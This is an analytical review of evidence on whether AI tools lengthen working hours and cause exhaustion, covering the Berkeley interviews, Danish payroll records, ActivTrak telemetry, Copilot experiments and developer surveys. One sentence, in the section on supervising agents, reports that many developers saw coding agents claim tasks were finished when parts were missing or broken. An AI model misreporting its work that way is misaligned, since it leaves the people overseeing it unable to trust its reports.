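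The longer comparison is more precise, but it mostly concerns older technology. The patents it uses include automatic text completion from 2002 and multi-touch gestures from 2013, so its results may apply more to computerized work in general than to the tools Ye watched people use. The estimate of 1.15 hours is the most reliable of the long-run estimates, because comparing each occupation with its own past removes permanent differences between occupations, such as analysts and barbers.

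### Who is watched and who can leave

Longer hours in occupations exposed to AI fit every account of the extra work, including one in which people work more because they enjoy their new abilities. The results on monitoring and bargaining power better distinguish between the accounts.

When the pandemic sent office workers home in 2020, many employers turned to software that tracks what people do on their computers. Jiang and colleagues had a GPT model rate how much AI could improve monitoring in each of 65 occupations that people could do remotely. Employees in the occupations with higher ratings worked longer after 2020, but self-employed people in similar work did not. The increase was clear for software used to direct or evaluate people's work, but not for software used to punish or reward them.

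The model predicts this contrast with self-employed people. But only about a tenth of the survey's respondents were self-employed, so the study could have missed a modest effect among them. The pandemic also changed remote jobs in other ways, and employees may have started answering messages at night because their colleagues did, regardless of monitoring software.

Jiang and colleagues measured bargaining power by occupation and state, using how far a few large companies dominated hiring and the number of vacancies per person employed. On average, moving from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up the ranking for how much AI helps workers went with 2.8 more hours of work a week. Where vacancies were most plentiful, the increase was 2.9 hours smaller, enough to cancel an average-sized effect. Where hiring was least dominated by large companies, the increase was only 0.75 hours smaller,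 and that difference could more easily be due to chance.

If people worked longer only because AI made work more rewarding, those with plenty of other job offers should have done so too. Their different response is the best evidence that some of the added time reflects weak bargaining power, but it is indirect. Places with many vacancies may differ in other ways, such as having more young companies or a different mix of jobs.

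Product competition seems to matter less. The increase was 1.55 hours smaller in industries where a few companies made most of the sales, but the difference was smaller and statistically uncertain when competition was measured by how similar companies' products were.

In return, employees' hourly wages rose where AI helped them more. But in occupations more exposed to AI, reviews on Glassdoor, a site where people rate their employers, were slightly worse. Overall satisfaction was only 0.026 points lower on a five-point scale, and complaints about surveillance were about 9% more common. Employers' profits were higher when Jiang and colleagues' model predicted longer hours for their staff.

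Jiang and colleagues doubt that fear of unemployment explains the longer hours. Occupations more exposed to AI had no clear rise in layoffs or in complaints about job security, and more of their workers left for bigger companies or more senior roles. This is good evidence for most of the economy up to 2023, but we can infer little from it about a technology company in 2025, because the researchers excluded the technology sector and their data end before its later layoffs.

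### Long weeks at AI companies

Some staff at companies that build AI describe much stronger pressure. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarizes interviews that the BBC published in August. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said that major development pushes could last weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former OpenAI technical employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Meta staff spoke of being "drafted" onto AI teams, and one former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit.

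OpenAI had encouraged other companies to try four-day weeks without cutting pay, but the former employee said the company hadn't tried one itself. TechSpot also reports that Meta's chief technology officer said employees should use AI's productivity gains to do more work, and called a request for extra days off "very dumb."

These interviews are weak evidence about how using AI changes a job. The employees were in a race to build AI, and people in such races worked exhausting hours long before chatbots existed. People who agree to talk to a reporter about their hours may also have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The interviews do show that an employer can have some of the best labor-saving tools available and still demand very long weeks.

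Even on AI teams, people disagree about whether the long hours are voluntary. In PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, an account of a Wall Street Journal report, many AI workers said that the pace had worn them down but that they kept these hours by choice. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said there were too many good ideas to leave unexplored, but also described "a competition against time." Sewak's explanation combines pleasure in the work with fear of losing the race, and someone who feels both may not be able to tell which keeps them working.

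### Rank and rising expectations

People's freedom to refuse extra work also depends on their position. Desikan (2026) argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that generative AI affects software engineers differently depending on their rank, and that much of the dispute about working time concerns "who keeps the hours the tools save." Desikan, a researcher who used to work in the technology industry, drew on engineers' writing and more than four million posts and comments from two online forums.

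Desikan contrasts Willison, who chooses both projects and hours and can stop work when tired, with a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company. The junior engineer felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code," passing a manager's instructions to the AI, and worried that any new model might make the job unnecessary. The engineer also had a manager to satisfy and good reason to look productive. Desikan also points to offshore engineers in cities such as Bangalore, who are further from the center of the industry and whose jobs grew out of demand for cheap code.

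Desikan acknowledges that the forums tend to attract founders and senior engineers, so the people with the least power are probably underrepresented there. Willison has no boss setting the pace but still gets worn out by the tools, which is hard to explain if employers alone are to blame. Rank may still determine whether a tired person can stop.

The public sector is a useful comparison because government offices and public schools don't normally compete for customers. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 29% of AI users reported higher expectations. The share was more than half in South Africa but less than 20% in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union countries surveyed.

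AI adoption by employers was also highest in South Africa, where just over half of respondents said their organization had adopted it, compared with 36% in the United Kingdom, 32% in the United States and 19% in the European Union. More than 70% of South African users said AI had changed the scope of their daily work, against around 40% elsewhere. Similarly, in technology and digital services, the profession with the highest organizational adoption, nearly half of users reported higher expectations, compared with around 20% in other professions.

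This is consistent with managers asking for more once they know about the tools. But the South African respondents were also younger, more often supervisors and more likely to work in technology, and they used AI more frequently. Any of these differences could raise expectations without pressure from managers. Fear of losing a job seems a poor explanation in this sector, since only 16% of AI users were worried about job security, compared with 23% of nonusers. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that higher demands may be absorbing the time AI saves, although 67% of users also said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work.

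### How people overwork without orders

Two older studies help explain how people can end up working more than they want to when nobody has told them to. Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013), in *The Autonomy Paradox*, studied professionals who handled their email on mobile devices. Being able to reply from anywhere gave each person flexibility and peace of mind. But as more of them did so, they came to expect quick replies from one another. It became harder for anyone to disconnect, and they ended up working everywhere and all the time. The professionals saw their use of the devices as proof of their independence, even though it reduced that independence.

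A made-up example shows how free choices can produce this result. Two colleagues each decide whether to answer messages in the evening. Anyone who answers loses 2 points of rest. If only one answers, that person gains 3 points of credit at work and the other loses 3. The table shows one colleague's total.

| | The other answers | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the evening | −2 | +1 |
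| Doesn't answer | −3 | 0 |

Each person does better by answering, whatever the other does. Both therefore answer and end up with −2, although they would each have had 0 if neither had answered. No manager has to order them to answer, and each could truthfully tell an interviewer that they chose to do so.

AI could have the same effect on output as mobile email had on availability. However, Mazmanian and colleagues also found that professionals were balancing their independence against a real commitment to colleagues and clients. Someone who answers a worried client at night may feel obliged to and still think it was right.

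Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, found that people can push themselves to work harder even without a colleague to keep up with. They studied a factory in India that makes men's suits. In late 2012, its managers installed scanners on two of the nine pants lines and one of the three jacket lines. They did this overnight and without notice, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time*. Workers scanned a tag on each garment, and a small screen showed how many pieces they had finished and their efficiency as a percentage of a target.

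Workers still earned a fixed daily wage. Supervisors had little access to the efficiency figures, which were on a computer on another floor, and workers told the researchers that nobody acted on them. Even so, workers began treating the numbers as a private game. Many aimed for 100% efficiency, although the engineers expected only 80% and the factory's average was about 60%. One worker who reached 80% would try for 81% the next day. Ranganathan and Benson call this "auto-gamification" and attribute it to a clear personal goal, the chance to beat one's own record, and instant private feedback.

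They then compared daily productivity before and after the change on lines with and without scanners. Measurement raised productivity on pants, which were simple to make, and lowered it on jackets, which took about three times as long and depended more on skill. People sewing pants thought the count was a fair measure of their work and enjoyed the game. People sewing jackets cared more about quality and felt the scanners reduced them to a number. One of them didn't enjoy the game but found it hard not to get "sucked into" it.

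The study shows that people can put in extra effort without a bonus or a threat, which supports Ranganathan and Ye's account. But the workplace still had some pressure. Managers had chosen what to count, and one jacket worker called the scanner a "watchman machine." The fieldwork began about a year and a half after the scanners arrived, so the researchers did not see the habit form.

Using a chatbot resembles the game in some respects, because feedback is immediate and private, and a person can always try to finish one more task before lunch. But published accounts of the Haas study mention no on-screen score, and most work at a software company is closer to making jackets than pants. If the factory's results carry over, managers who count prompts or pull requests to motivate people could make their work feel worse. At the company with the doubling target, the count came from management and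 was far from private.

### How to tell choice from pressure

The company in the Haas study didn't require anyone to use AI, but Ranganathan and Ye report that expectations rose as colleagues did more, so both sides can cite it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people would keep doing the extra work if nobody expected it of them.

Researchers could test whether employees take on extra work freely by checking whether those who turned down extra tasks or stopped prompting AI at lunch later got worse reviews, duller assignments or fewer promotions. If they did, colleagues who kept going were not choosing freely, even if they said otherwise in interviews. If nothing happened to them, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who refuse are often those who risk the least by doing so. The published accounts of the Haas study don't describe any such cases.

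Comparing self-employed AI users with employees who use the same tools would help show whether employers drive the extra work. If both groups' workdays lengthen by the same amount, employers can't be the main cause, although clients and competitors still could be.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. A company could give every team the same AI tools and guarantee a random half of them that extra output over the next year would not count in reviews or raise future targets. If people in ordinary teams worked four extra hours a week and those with the guarantee worked only one, management's expectations would account for about three of the four hours. The remaining hour would reflect enjoyment, habit or pressure from colleagues and clients. The company could also hide some teams' output from the others to measure the effect of colleagues. Employees would have to believe the guarantee,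 which might be difficult at a company that had recently laid people off.

The timing of the difference would matter as much as its size. If Ranganathan and Ye are right that people start out of curiosity and expectations become firm later, the two groups should do similar amounts of extra work in the first month, and the gap between them should grow over the year. If pressure drives the work from the beginning, people with the guarantee should do less of it from the first weeks.

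## Whether people who use AI work longer hours

Such an experiment would need a reliable way to count working hours, and existing studies count them in very different ways. Danish official records show no change in the hours of people who use AI chatbots. ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, found that AI users' workdays were up to 90 minutes longer than other people's. Both findings can be accurate, because the studies measure different things and compare different kinds of people.

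### Official records in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including teaching, marketing, IT support and software development. They linked the answers to monthly official records through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and compared changes in hours and pay between people who started using chatbots and similar people who did not.

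They found no effect on either, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. In a standard Danish full-time week of 37 hours, that limit is:

37 × 0.02 = 0.74 hours, or about 44 minutes

So any increase chatbots caused in the average user's recorded hours was less than nine minutes a day. But in the US time diaries, Jiang and colleagues linked higher exposure to generative AI with 3.75 extra hours of work a week.

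Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that promoted chatbots with those that didn't, and again found no effect on hours. If AI raises expectations for everyone in an office, including people who never use it, the effect should show up in a comparison between workplaces even though it wouldn't in one between colleagues.

According to the summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 85% of users put the time that chatbots saved them into other job tasks. Far fewer used it to do more of the task that had become faster or to take more leisure. This fits Ranganathan and Ye's observation that saved time rarely turns into rest, but the other tasks may already have been next on users' to-do lists.

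Of the new tasks that chatbots created, about 42% involved producing content, 35% involved reviewing AI output or checking that its use followed the rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the way people worked. Some tasks fell into more than one group. The reviewing tasks included teachers checking whether students had used AI to write their homework. Teachers who don't use chatbots may have to do this too, so comparing users with nonusers can miss some of the work that AI creates.

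In the Danish data, chatbot users worked more in their latest occupation than similar nonusers did, by about 4% of a full-time job. This difference reflects moves into new occupations, often IT support or clerical work, rather than a longer working week.

### What the Danish records can miss

Records like these generally come from employers' payrolls, so they measure paid hours best. A salaried marketer with a 37-hour contract will usually be recorded as working 37 hours, even if she also spends an hour working with a chatbot on Tuesday evening. Ranganathan and Ye described this kind of after-hours work.

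Payroll records can miss reductions in work for the same reason. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, AI reduced active working time by 1.4% across all workers, including nonusers, but workers seem to have taken most of the time saved as leisure on the job. Payroll records would show no change because they were still at work on full pay.

An average can also hide a small group whose hours did grow. Suppose a fifth of chatbot users worked three extra hours a week and the rest worked the same hours as before. The average increase would be 0.6 hours, or 1.6% of a 37-hour week, which Humlum and Vestergaard could not rule out. But they also found no effect on earnings when they looked separately at daily users, people who saved more than an hour a day and people with new AI tasks. A large amount of paid overtime in any of these groups should have raised its earnings, although unpaid overtime would not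 have.

Records of hours worked don't measure how much people do in each hour. Two of the three changes that Ranganathan and Ye describe, a faster pace and a wider range of tasks, could therefore have happened throughout Denmark without changing these records.

The Danish data also end before AI agents became common. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the use of Codex, an agent made by OpenAI, where several of them work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside its original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. An agent working on a task that long gives its user a reason to check on it in the evening, unlike a chatbot that answers in seconds.

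### ActivTrak's conflicting results

ActivTrak's software records activity on employees' computers, so it can detect unpaid evening work that payroll records would miss. The company has published at least three analyses of AI use in 2026, and their findings conflict.

*AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) describes ActivTrak's analysis of 10,584 users for the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent rose in every category, by between 27% and 346%, including 104% for email, 145% for chat and messaging, and 94% for business management tools. ActivTrak concluded, "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads."

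These percentages can't describe the whole workday. If every part of a day grows by at least 27%, the total must also grow by at least 27%:

8 hours × 1.27 ≈ 10 hours 10 minutes

In ActivTrak's later analysis, AI users' days averaged no more than 9.1 hours from first to last activity, including pauses. The categories may therefore leave out much of the day, or the percentages may be averages that give too much weight to small changes. For example, if one employee's daily email time rises from 10 minutes to 30 (up 200%) and another's falls from 100 to 90 (down 10%), the average change is a 95% increase, but their combined time rises only 9%, from 110 minutes to 120. Burleigh doesn't explain how ActivTrak calculated its averages.

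A more serious problem is that Burleigh describes no comparison group. People often change how they work for the same reason they start using AI. An employee who takes over a large project may start writing twice as many emails and using a chatbot to keep up. In that case, the extra work would have led to the AI use rather than resulted from it.

Microsoft researchers faced a similar problem in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a study of the programming assistant that used 43 weeks of data on 16,223 of the company's engineers. They compared each engineer with themselves over time, which removed lasting differences in skill, role and team. But engineers might use Copilot most in busy weeks, when they get more of everything done, so the researchers also adjusted for the time each person spent coding and browsing. That adjustment makes sense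 in a study of output, but a study of hours can't use it because it would remove the change the study is meant to measure.

Burleigh also reports that the average stretch of uninterrupted, focused work became 9% shorter and that focused hours fell by 2%. These figures fit Ye's description of a fragmented day better than the large percentages do, but they don't show that the day became longer.

ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, released in late October 2026, compared AI users with nonusers in a study of 9,140 workers. AI users had average workday spans of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, against 7.6 for nonusers. This difference of 48 to 90 minutes a day is at least five times the largest effect consistent with the Danish estimates.

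Part of the difference may come from how ActivTrak sorted people. Tech Times UK reports that heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day with AI tools, over at least five sessions. Regular users spent 10 to 45 minutes and light users less than 10. Someone with a longer day has more time to reach 45 minutes. If everybody used AI for 9% of the day, a person who worked eight hours would use it for 43 minutes and count as a regular user, while one who worked nine hours would use it for 49 minutes and could count as a heavy user. In that case, heavy users would have longer days even if AI had no effect on anyone's hours.

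The groups may also have differed before AI arrived. Managers, for instance, may work longer than average and have more documents to summarize. In the Danish study, chatbot users earned more than nonusers in 2024, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. A researcher with only the 2024 figures might have concluded that chatbots raise pay. ActivTrak's comparison similarly doesn't show how long the AI users worked before they started using it. Gabriela Mauch, who heads the company's research lab, still said that AI "contributes to longer workdays."

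Some details of the analysis also cast doubt on the idea that AI mainly pushes work into the evening. Heavy users did 18 more minutes of after-hours work than nonusers, but the share of their day outside scheduled hours was almost the same, 32.3% against 31.9%, so their extra time was spread over the whole day. Nonusers also did nearly a third of their work outside scheduled hours. Such a high share suggests that many of the schedules in the software didn't match the hours people normally kept.

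Heavy users worked for an average of 37.8 minutes without interruption, compared with 48.2 minutes for light users. They also switched applications 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 for nonusers. But the switching rate depended on where people used the AI. People whose AI was part of their main work program switched 0.6 times an hour, less often than nonusers, while those who opened it in a browser switched between 1.7 and 4.2 times. Some of the switching may therefore come from moving text between windows, which better software could reduce.

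In mid-2026, ActivTrak's *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) reached a very different conclusion. It analyzed 120,620 users at 1,009 organizations from the last quarter of 2025 through the second quarter of 2026. AI users had 17 more minutes of productive time a day than nonusers (6 hours 34 minutes against 6 hours 17 minutes). But the small group that used AI most deeply had an average workday span of 6 hours 46 minutes, 19 minutes shorter than the group with the next-deepest use. Altemus took this as a sign that AI leads to efficiency rather than overwork.

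How people were sorted may again explain part of the result. To reach the deepest group, only 2% of the workforce, a person had to use AI often and spend more than 10% of their time in an AI application. Forty-five minutes a day passes that threshold in a seven-hour day but not in an eight-hour one. A rule based on share of time therefore makes people with short days more likely to qualify, while a rule based on minutes does the opposite.

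The reported lengths also differ. AI users had a span of at least 8.4 hours in the October analysis, while the two most active groups in the mid-year analysis had spans of about 7 hours. Both analyses cover the spring of 2026 and use the term "workday span," so ActivTrak must have selected different people or calculated the span differently.

Other companies define "AI users" differently. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), Microsoft's dashboard for employers counts anyone who has deliberately used its Copilot assistant at least once in the past 28 days as an active user. This groups a person who asked for one meeting summary with someone who runs agents all day. If AI lengthens the workday only for heavy users, the average for all users will barely change.

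### An experiment with Microsoft's Copilot

Random assignment avoids the problem of busy people choosing to use AI. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 companies in the early days of Copilot, which Microsoft had built into its programs for email, meetings and writing. Workers were given access at random. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which had an interest in the outcome, but random assignment left little room for that interest to influence who was in each group.

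In the second half of the six-month experiment, people who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside their regular hours. About 80% of those with access used it. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

An earlier version of the paper gives more detail. Before the experiment, people spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by about 1.3 hours, averaged over everyone who received it, whether they used it or not. To estimate the effect on regular users, the researchers couldn't simply compare them with everyone else, since people had chosen how much to use it. Instead they used this relationship:

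effect on regular users = effect of access ÷ share of people whom access turned into regular users

The published estimates imply a share of about 36%, so the effect on regular users was 1.29 ÷ 0.36, or roughly 3.6 hours a week. This assumes that access made no difference to people who rarely used Copilot. The later version counts more people as users, which helps explain its lower estimate per user.

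Regular users also cut the time they spent on email outside regular hours by about 50 minutes a week, from an average of 2.2 hours. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they were doing roughly the same work in less time. Their time in meetings and in Microsoft Word did not clearly change, nor did the number of documents they mainly wrote.

These results go against two parts of Ranganathan and Ye's account, since the tool reduced evening email and people did not visibly widen their jobs. But email is unusual work because most of it comes from other people, so answering it faster doesn't create much more to answer, whereas a software product can always have another feature. Dillon and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Working faster saves time when people have no use for more output, but when they do, the extra output can cancel the saving.

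The experiment couldn't measure how people used the hours they saved. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time," which the researchers defined as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the regular workday without email. During those blocks, a person might have been writing a strategy paper, talking to a colleague or drinking coffee.

Most participants also had few colleagues with Copilot. For half of them, fewer than about 12% of their closest coworkers had access. In the other half, the average was 37%. The researchers found no significant difference between the halves, but both had far less access than the company in the Haas study, where every employee could use AI. If one person in a team of eight answers email faster, the other seven have little reason to change what they expect of one another. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when one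 person gets an assistant, but it only weakly supports conclusions about a whole company getting one.

It also took place when Copilot mainly helped people summarize, search and draft, and could not yet run several agents on different pieces of software at once.

### Counting actions and code changes

A later Microsoft Research study suggests that heavy AI users do more, although it counted their actions, not their hours. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions*, the researchers used activity records from Microsoft 365, the company's office software, to compare changes among people who adopted AI with changes among others over the same period. For heavy users, adoption was associated with 21.2% more actions in programs for producing work and 7.1% more in programs for communicating.

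"Heavy" here means more than 100 uses in 20 weeks, or more than one each working day. Developers who run several agents at once use AI much more than that.

People who perform more actions may be working longer hours or performing more actions per hour. Someone who went from 200 actions in an eight-hour day to 242 could now be working 9.7 hours at the same rate, or still working eight hours but performing about 30 actions an hour instead of 25. The extra actions may also have taken no extra effort, since pasting in three paragraphs from an AI and adjusting their headings can create many actions quickly. People who had a busy 20 weeks would also have been more likely to pass 100 uses, so some of the increase may be unrelated to AI.

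The result differs from that of Dillon and colleagues, who detected no change in the amount of work. But they estimated the effect of offering Copilot to people at random, while the later figures describe people who kept using it.

The time of day on each commit, or saved change to the code, roughly shows when a programmer works. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched public projects for comments in which developers said they had used AI, such as "generated by ChatGPT." They found 12,749 commits containing AI-generated code and matched them with commits made in the same projects before such code first appeared there.

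Commits involving AI were slightly more likely than other commits to fall outside working hours (37.2% against 35.8%), but the researchers found no consistent difference at weekends. Commits involving AI were less likely to fall in the 30 days before a release (62.2% against 69.4%), which suggests that developers were avoiding AI-written code when a mistake would do the most harm.

A difference of 1.4 percentage points is too small to be strong evidence that AI leads people to work more in the evenings. It also reflects when commits were made, not how long people worked. If a developer used to make four commits during the day and one at night, and AI let them split the night's work into two commits, their share of night commits would rise but their hours would stay the same. The matched commits came from earlier in each project, so a change in who worked on it could also have shifted the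 times.

The study found that AI-involved code needed more follow-up changes over the next 30 and 90 days and took longer to settle, although a small number of commits accounted for much of this. A developer who saves an hour in June may have to use part of it for repairs in August. Records of hours could easily miss this later work, and a study that follows people for only a few weeks after they adopt AI would include the time saved but not the repairs.

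### How the measures compare

The table shows how each way of measuring work would respond to three changes like those that Ye saw or heard about.

| Measure | A few prompts at lunch | One prompt at 9 p.m. | Three tasks at once instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours in official records | No change | No change | No change |
| Time diary | Small change, if the person remembers | Probably no change | No change |
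| Workday span | No change | Several hours longer | No change |
| Active computer time | A few minutes longer | About a minute longer | Little change |
| Time stamps on code | Change only if the person saves code | Change only if the person saves code | Probably more commits |
| Actions in office software | More actions | Slightly more actions | More actions |

None of them measures effort directly. Active computer time comes closest to counting the minutes people lose from their breaks, but it counts an hour of easy reading the same as an hour of checking three agents. To study a change like the one in the Haas account, researchers would need both active time and a measure of how demanding the work was.

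The studies also differ in whom they compare and when.

| Source | Measure | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Hours in official records | Chatbot users and similar nonusers, before and after adoption | Through December 2024 | No effect, with a margin of 2% |
| Dillon and colleagues | Weekly time on email | Workers with and without access, chosen at random | Six months, early Copilot rollout | Two hours less for users |
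| Burleigh, on ActivTrak | Time by type of activity | The same users before and after adoption | 180 days each side, published March 2026 | 27% to 346% more |
| Tech Times UK, on ActivTrak | Workday span | AI users and nonusers | April–September 2026 | 8.4–9.1 hours against 7.6 |
| Altemus | Workday span | Deepest AI users and the group below | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | 6 h 46 min against 7 h 5 min |
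| Collab365 Spaces, on Microsoft Research | Actions in office software | Heavy users' change and other people's | 20 weeks, published 2026 | 21.2% more production, 7.1% more communication |
| Mao and colleagues | Share of commits outside working hours | AI-involved code and earlier code in the same projects | Code through December 2025 | 37.2% against 35.8% |

The Copilot experiment contradicts the Berkeley account most clearly, because workers with the tool did less evening work and didn't take on a wider range of tasks. Ranganathan and Ye could reply that expectations rise when colleagues see one another doing more, and few participants had colleagues with the tool. This reply defends the later part of their account better than the beginning, because they also say that jobs start to widen when individuals try things out of curiosity, which people can do even if none of their colleagues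 use AI. It seems plausible either that the early Copilot offered people little that was new to try or that workers at the company in the Haas study were unusually eager to experiment.

Danish records show that chatbots had not noticeably lengthened the paid week by the end of 2024. This contradicts the claim that AI adds hours to the average working week, but Ranganathan and Ye make a weaker claim. Workers can have a shorter lunch, a busier afternoon and a few prompts in the evening without their paid hours changing. The finding that 85% of users put saved time into other tasks is also consistent with part of the Berkeley account. Anyone who cites the Haas study as proof that AI lengthens the average working week would need to explain why the extra hours didn't appear in Denmark.

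ActivTrak's longer workday spans fit the Berkeley account, but they would also appear if AI had no effect and people with long days used it more. The shorter spans among the deepest AI users are no stronger evidence against the account. The extra actions in Microsoft 365 suggest denser work but don't establish it, and the times of code changes differ so little that they barely support either view.

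The timing of the studies makes the disagreement harder to settle. The two studies with the strongest comparisons mostly cover people using chatbots and early assistants. ActivTrak's 2026 data cover a period when agents were spreading, but can't separate the agents' effect from people's existing habits. A study by He and colleagues comes closest to filling this gap because it followed the same developers into April 2026. It found that the workday span grew by about 40 minutes after adoption, although the researchers warn that time stamps overstate any increase in hours.

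## Whether AI-assisted work exhausts people

People can end a day exhausted without working longer than usual, so records of hours can't show whether AI wears them out. Surveys and interviews are better evidence, but accounts of them often confuse three conditions. Busyness is the feeling of having a lot to do. Cognitive strain is mental tiredness from sustained checking, deciding and switching between tasks, and a good night's sleep may clear it. Burnout, which Ranganathan and Ye warn about, is a lasting condition that usually develops over months.

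An accountant can be very busy before a tax deadline and still sleep well, and someone who supervises four AI agents all morning may be drained after a short day, but neither necessarily has burnout.

### What the Berkeley interviews can show

Researchers usually measure burnout with questionnaires such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which covers emotional exhaustion, cynicism about work and a reduced sense of doing the job well. In *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion*, Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026) used its exhaustion questions to ask Finnish workers how often, from never to daily, they had feelings such as tiredness on getting up to face another working day. Other questionnaires, such as the NASA Task Load Index, measure how demanding a task is. The index has separate ratings for mental demand, time pressure and effort. It is one of the questionnaires that Gong,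 Bang and Lee (2026) accepted for their review of research on clinicians, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*.

| | Busyness | Cognitive strain | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | As long as the tasks pile up | Hours or days | Months or longer |
| Typical way to measure it | A question about workload | Ratings of mental demand or fatigue | A burnout questionnaire, ideally repeated |
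| Evidence from the Berkeley interviews | People described feeling busier | Some felt stretched or found breaks less restful | None published, only a warning |

Ye asked interviewees how they felt at the end of the day. The published accounts don't give the number who felt worn out, so the interviews are better evidence of heavier workloads than of regular exhaustion.

Some press reports presented the researchers' warning about burnout as a finding. Two Fortune articles show the change. In February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that nonstop work could lead to burnout. A month later, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that the larger workloads at the company had "led to more burnout."

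### Where the 62% burnout figure came from

Some online articles wrongly attribute specific burnout rates to the Berkeley study. *AI Burnout Is Real*, on the careers website The Interview Guys, says the study found that 62% of associates and 61% of entry-level workers had burnout from AI-related work, compared with 38% of top executives. TianPan.co's *UC Berkeley Study* repeats the numbers and adds that the company's staff had reached these levels "by month six of the study."

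Neither Ye's interview with Counts nor Quiroz-Gutierrez's report contains a burnout rate. The percentages would also be odd for a company of about 200 people. If it had eight top executives, 38% would be three people.

The same three percentages for the same three ranks appear in DHR Global's *Workforce Trends Report 2026* (2025). The executive search firm surveyed 1,500 desk workers, 500 each in North America, Europe and Asia. It published the results on November 18, 2025, before Ye had finished the fieldwork and almost three months before the Harvard Business Review article.

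DHR Global's percentages are the shares of people who said burnout had made them less engaged in their work, not burnout rates, and the question wasn't about AI. Respondents most often attributed burnout to overwhelming workloads (48%) and long hours (40%). In a separate question about generative AI, 55% of respondents said it made them more engaged.

The Interview Guys also write that 83% of workers in the Berkeley study said AI had increased their workload. The university's interview and the main press reports don't include this figure. It too may have come from DHR Global's survey, where 83% was the share of respondents with at least some burnout.

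### How a lighter workload can still be demanding

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite answer from software developers. In its August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who used AI coding agents, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said that agents had reduced the mental effort their tasks required.

The researchers also listed ten activities in supervising agents and asked how mentally demanding each one was. Of the 203 developers, 128 (63%) rated at least five of them as very or extremely demanding. The activities most often rated this way were reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

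Half of all respondents, 101 people, both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five activities this highly. That may sound like a contradiction, but it's close to the overlap one would expect if the two answers had nothing to do with each other:

0.83 × 0.63 ≈ 0.52

Someone's answer about workload is a poor indicator of how demanding they find supervision. Of the developers who found at least five activities very demanding, 79% still reported a lighter workload, compared with roughly 89% of the rest.

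The answers are compatible because workload measures how much there is to do compared with working without agents, whereas the supervision ratings measure how hard particular activities are while people are doing them.

Suppose a developer used to spend six hours a day writing code, at an effort of 5 on a scale of 10. With an agent, the same work takes three hours of supervision at an effort of 8. Multiplying hours by effort gives:

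- 6 × 5 = 30 without the agent
- 3 × 8 = 24 with the agent

The developer has less to do and uses less effort overall, even though supervising is harder than writing code was. But if the developer spends two of the three saved hours supervising extra work, the total effort rises to 5 × 8 = 40, a third more than before, even though the developer works one hour less. The developer could still truthfully say that agents made each feature less work. Ranganathan and Ye describe this second case, in which people fill the time they save.

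Wu and colleagues connect their results to Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of automation*, from the 1980s. Bainbridge observed that when a machine takes over most of a job, people can be left with the hardest part, monitoring a system they no longer operate. Agents make monitoring harder when their reports are unreliable. In the survey, 41% of developers often saw an agent report that it had finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

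In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) divides the extra work into two burdens. The oversight burden is the effort of reviewing, testing, repairing and integrating what the AI produces. Cognitive overload is the mental strain of evaluating, filtering and refining its suggestions. In Garousi's example, engineers ask an AI for code that checks data for errors, and it returns several versions with optional settings and extra functions. Even if every version works and needs no repair, someone has to decide which one suits the rest of the program.

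Someone writing code by hand makes many decisions gradually. With AI, they face those decisions all at once, and several of the options may look right. Garousi argues that this leads to more small decisions per task and more switching between prompting and reviewing, which may tire people even when the first draft takes seconds.

This is a useful explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. Garousi drew on eight sources found in the summer of 2025, seven of which were blog posts, LinkedIn posts and similar writing by practitioners. All but one discuss oversight, but only two discuss overload. Garousi presents the sources as illustrations, and the paper's graph of how hidden burdens reduce productivity is a sketch that isn't based on data. The paper also cites the Berkeley article as raising similar concerns, so it is not fully independent confirmation of that study.

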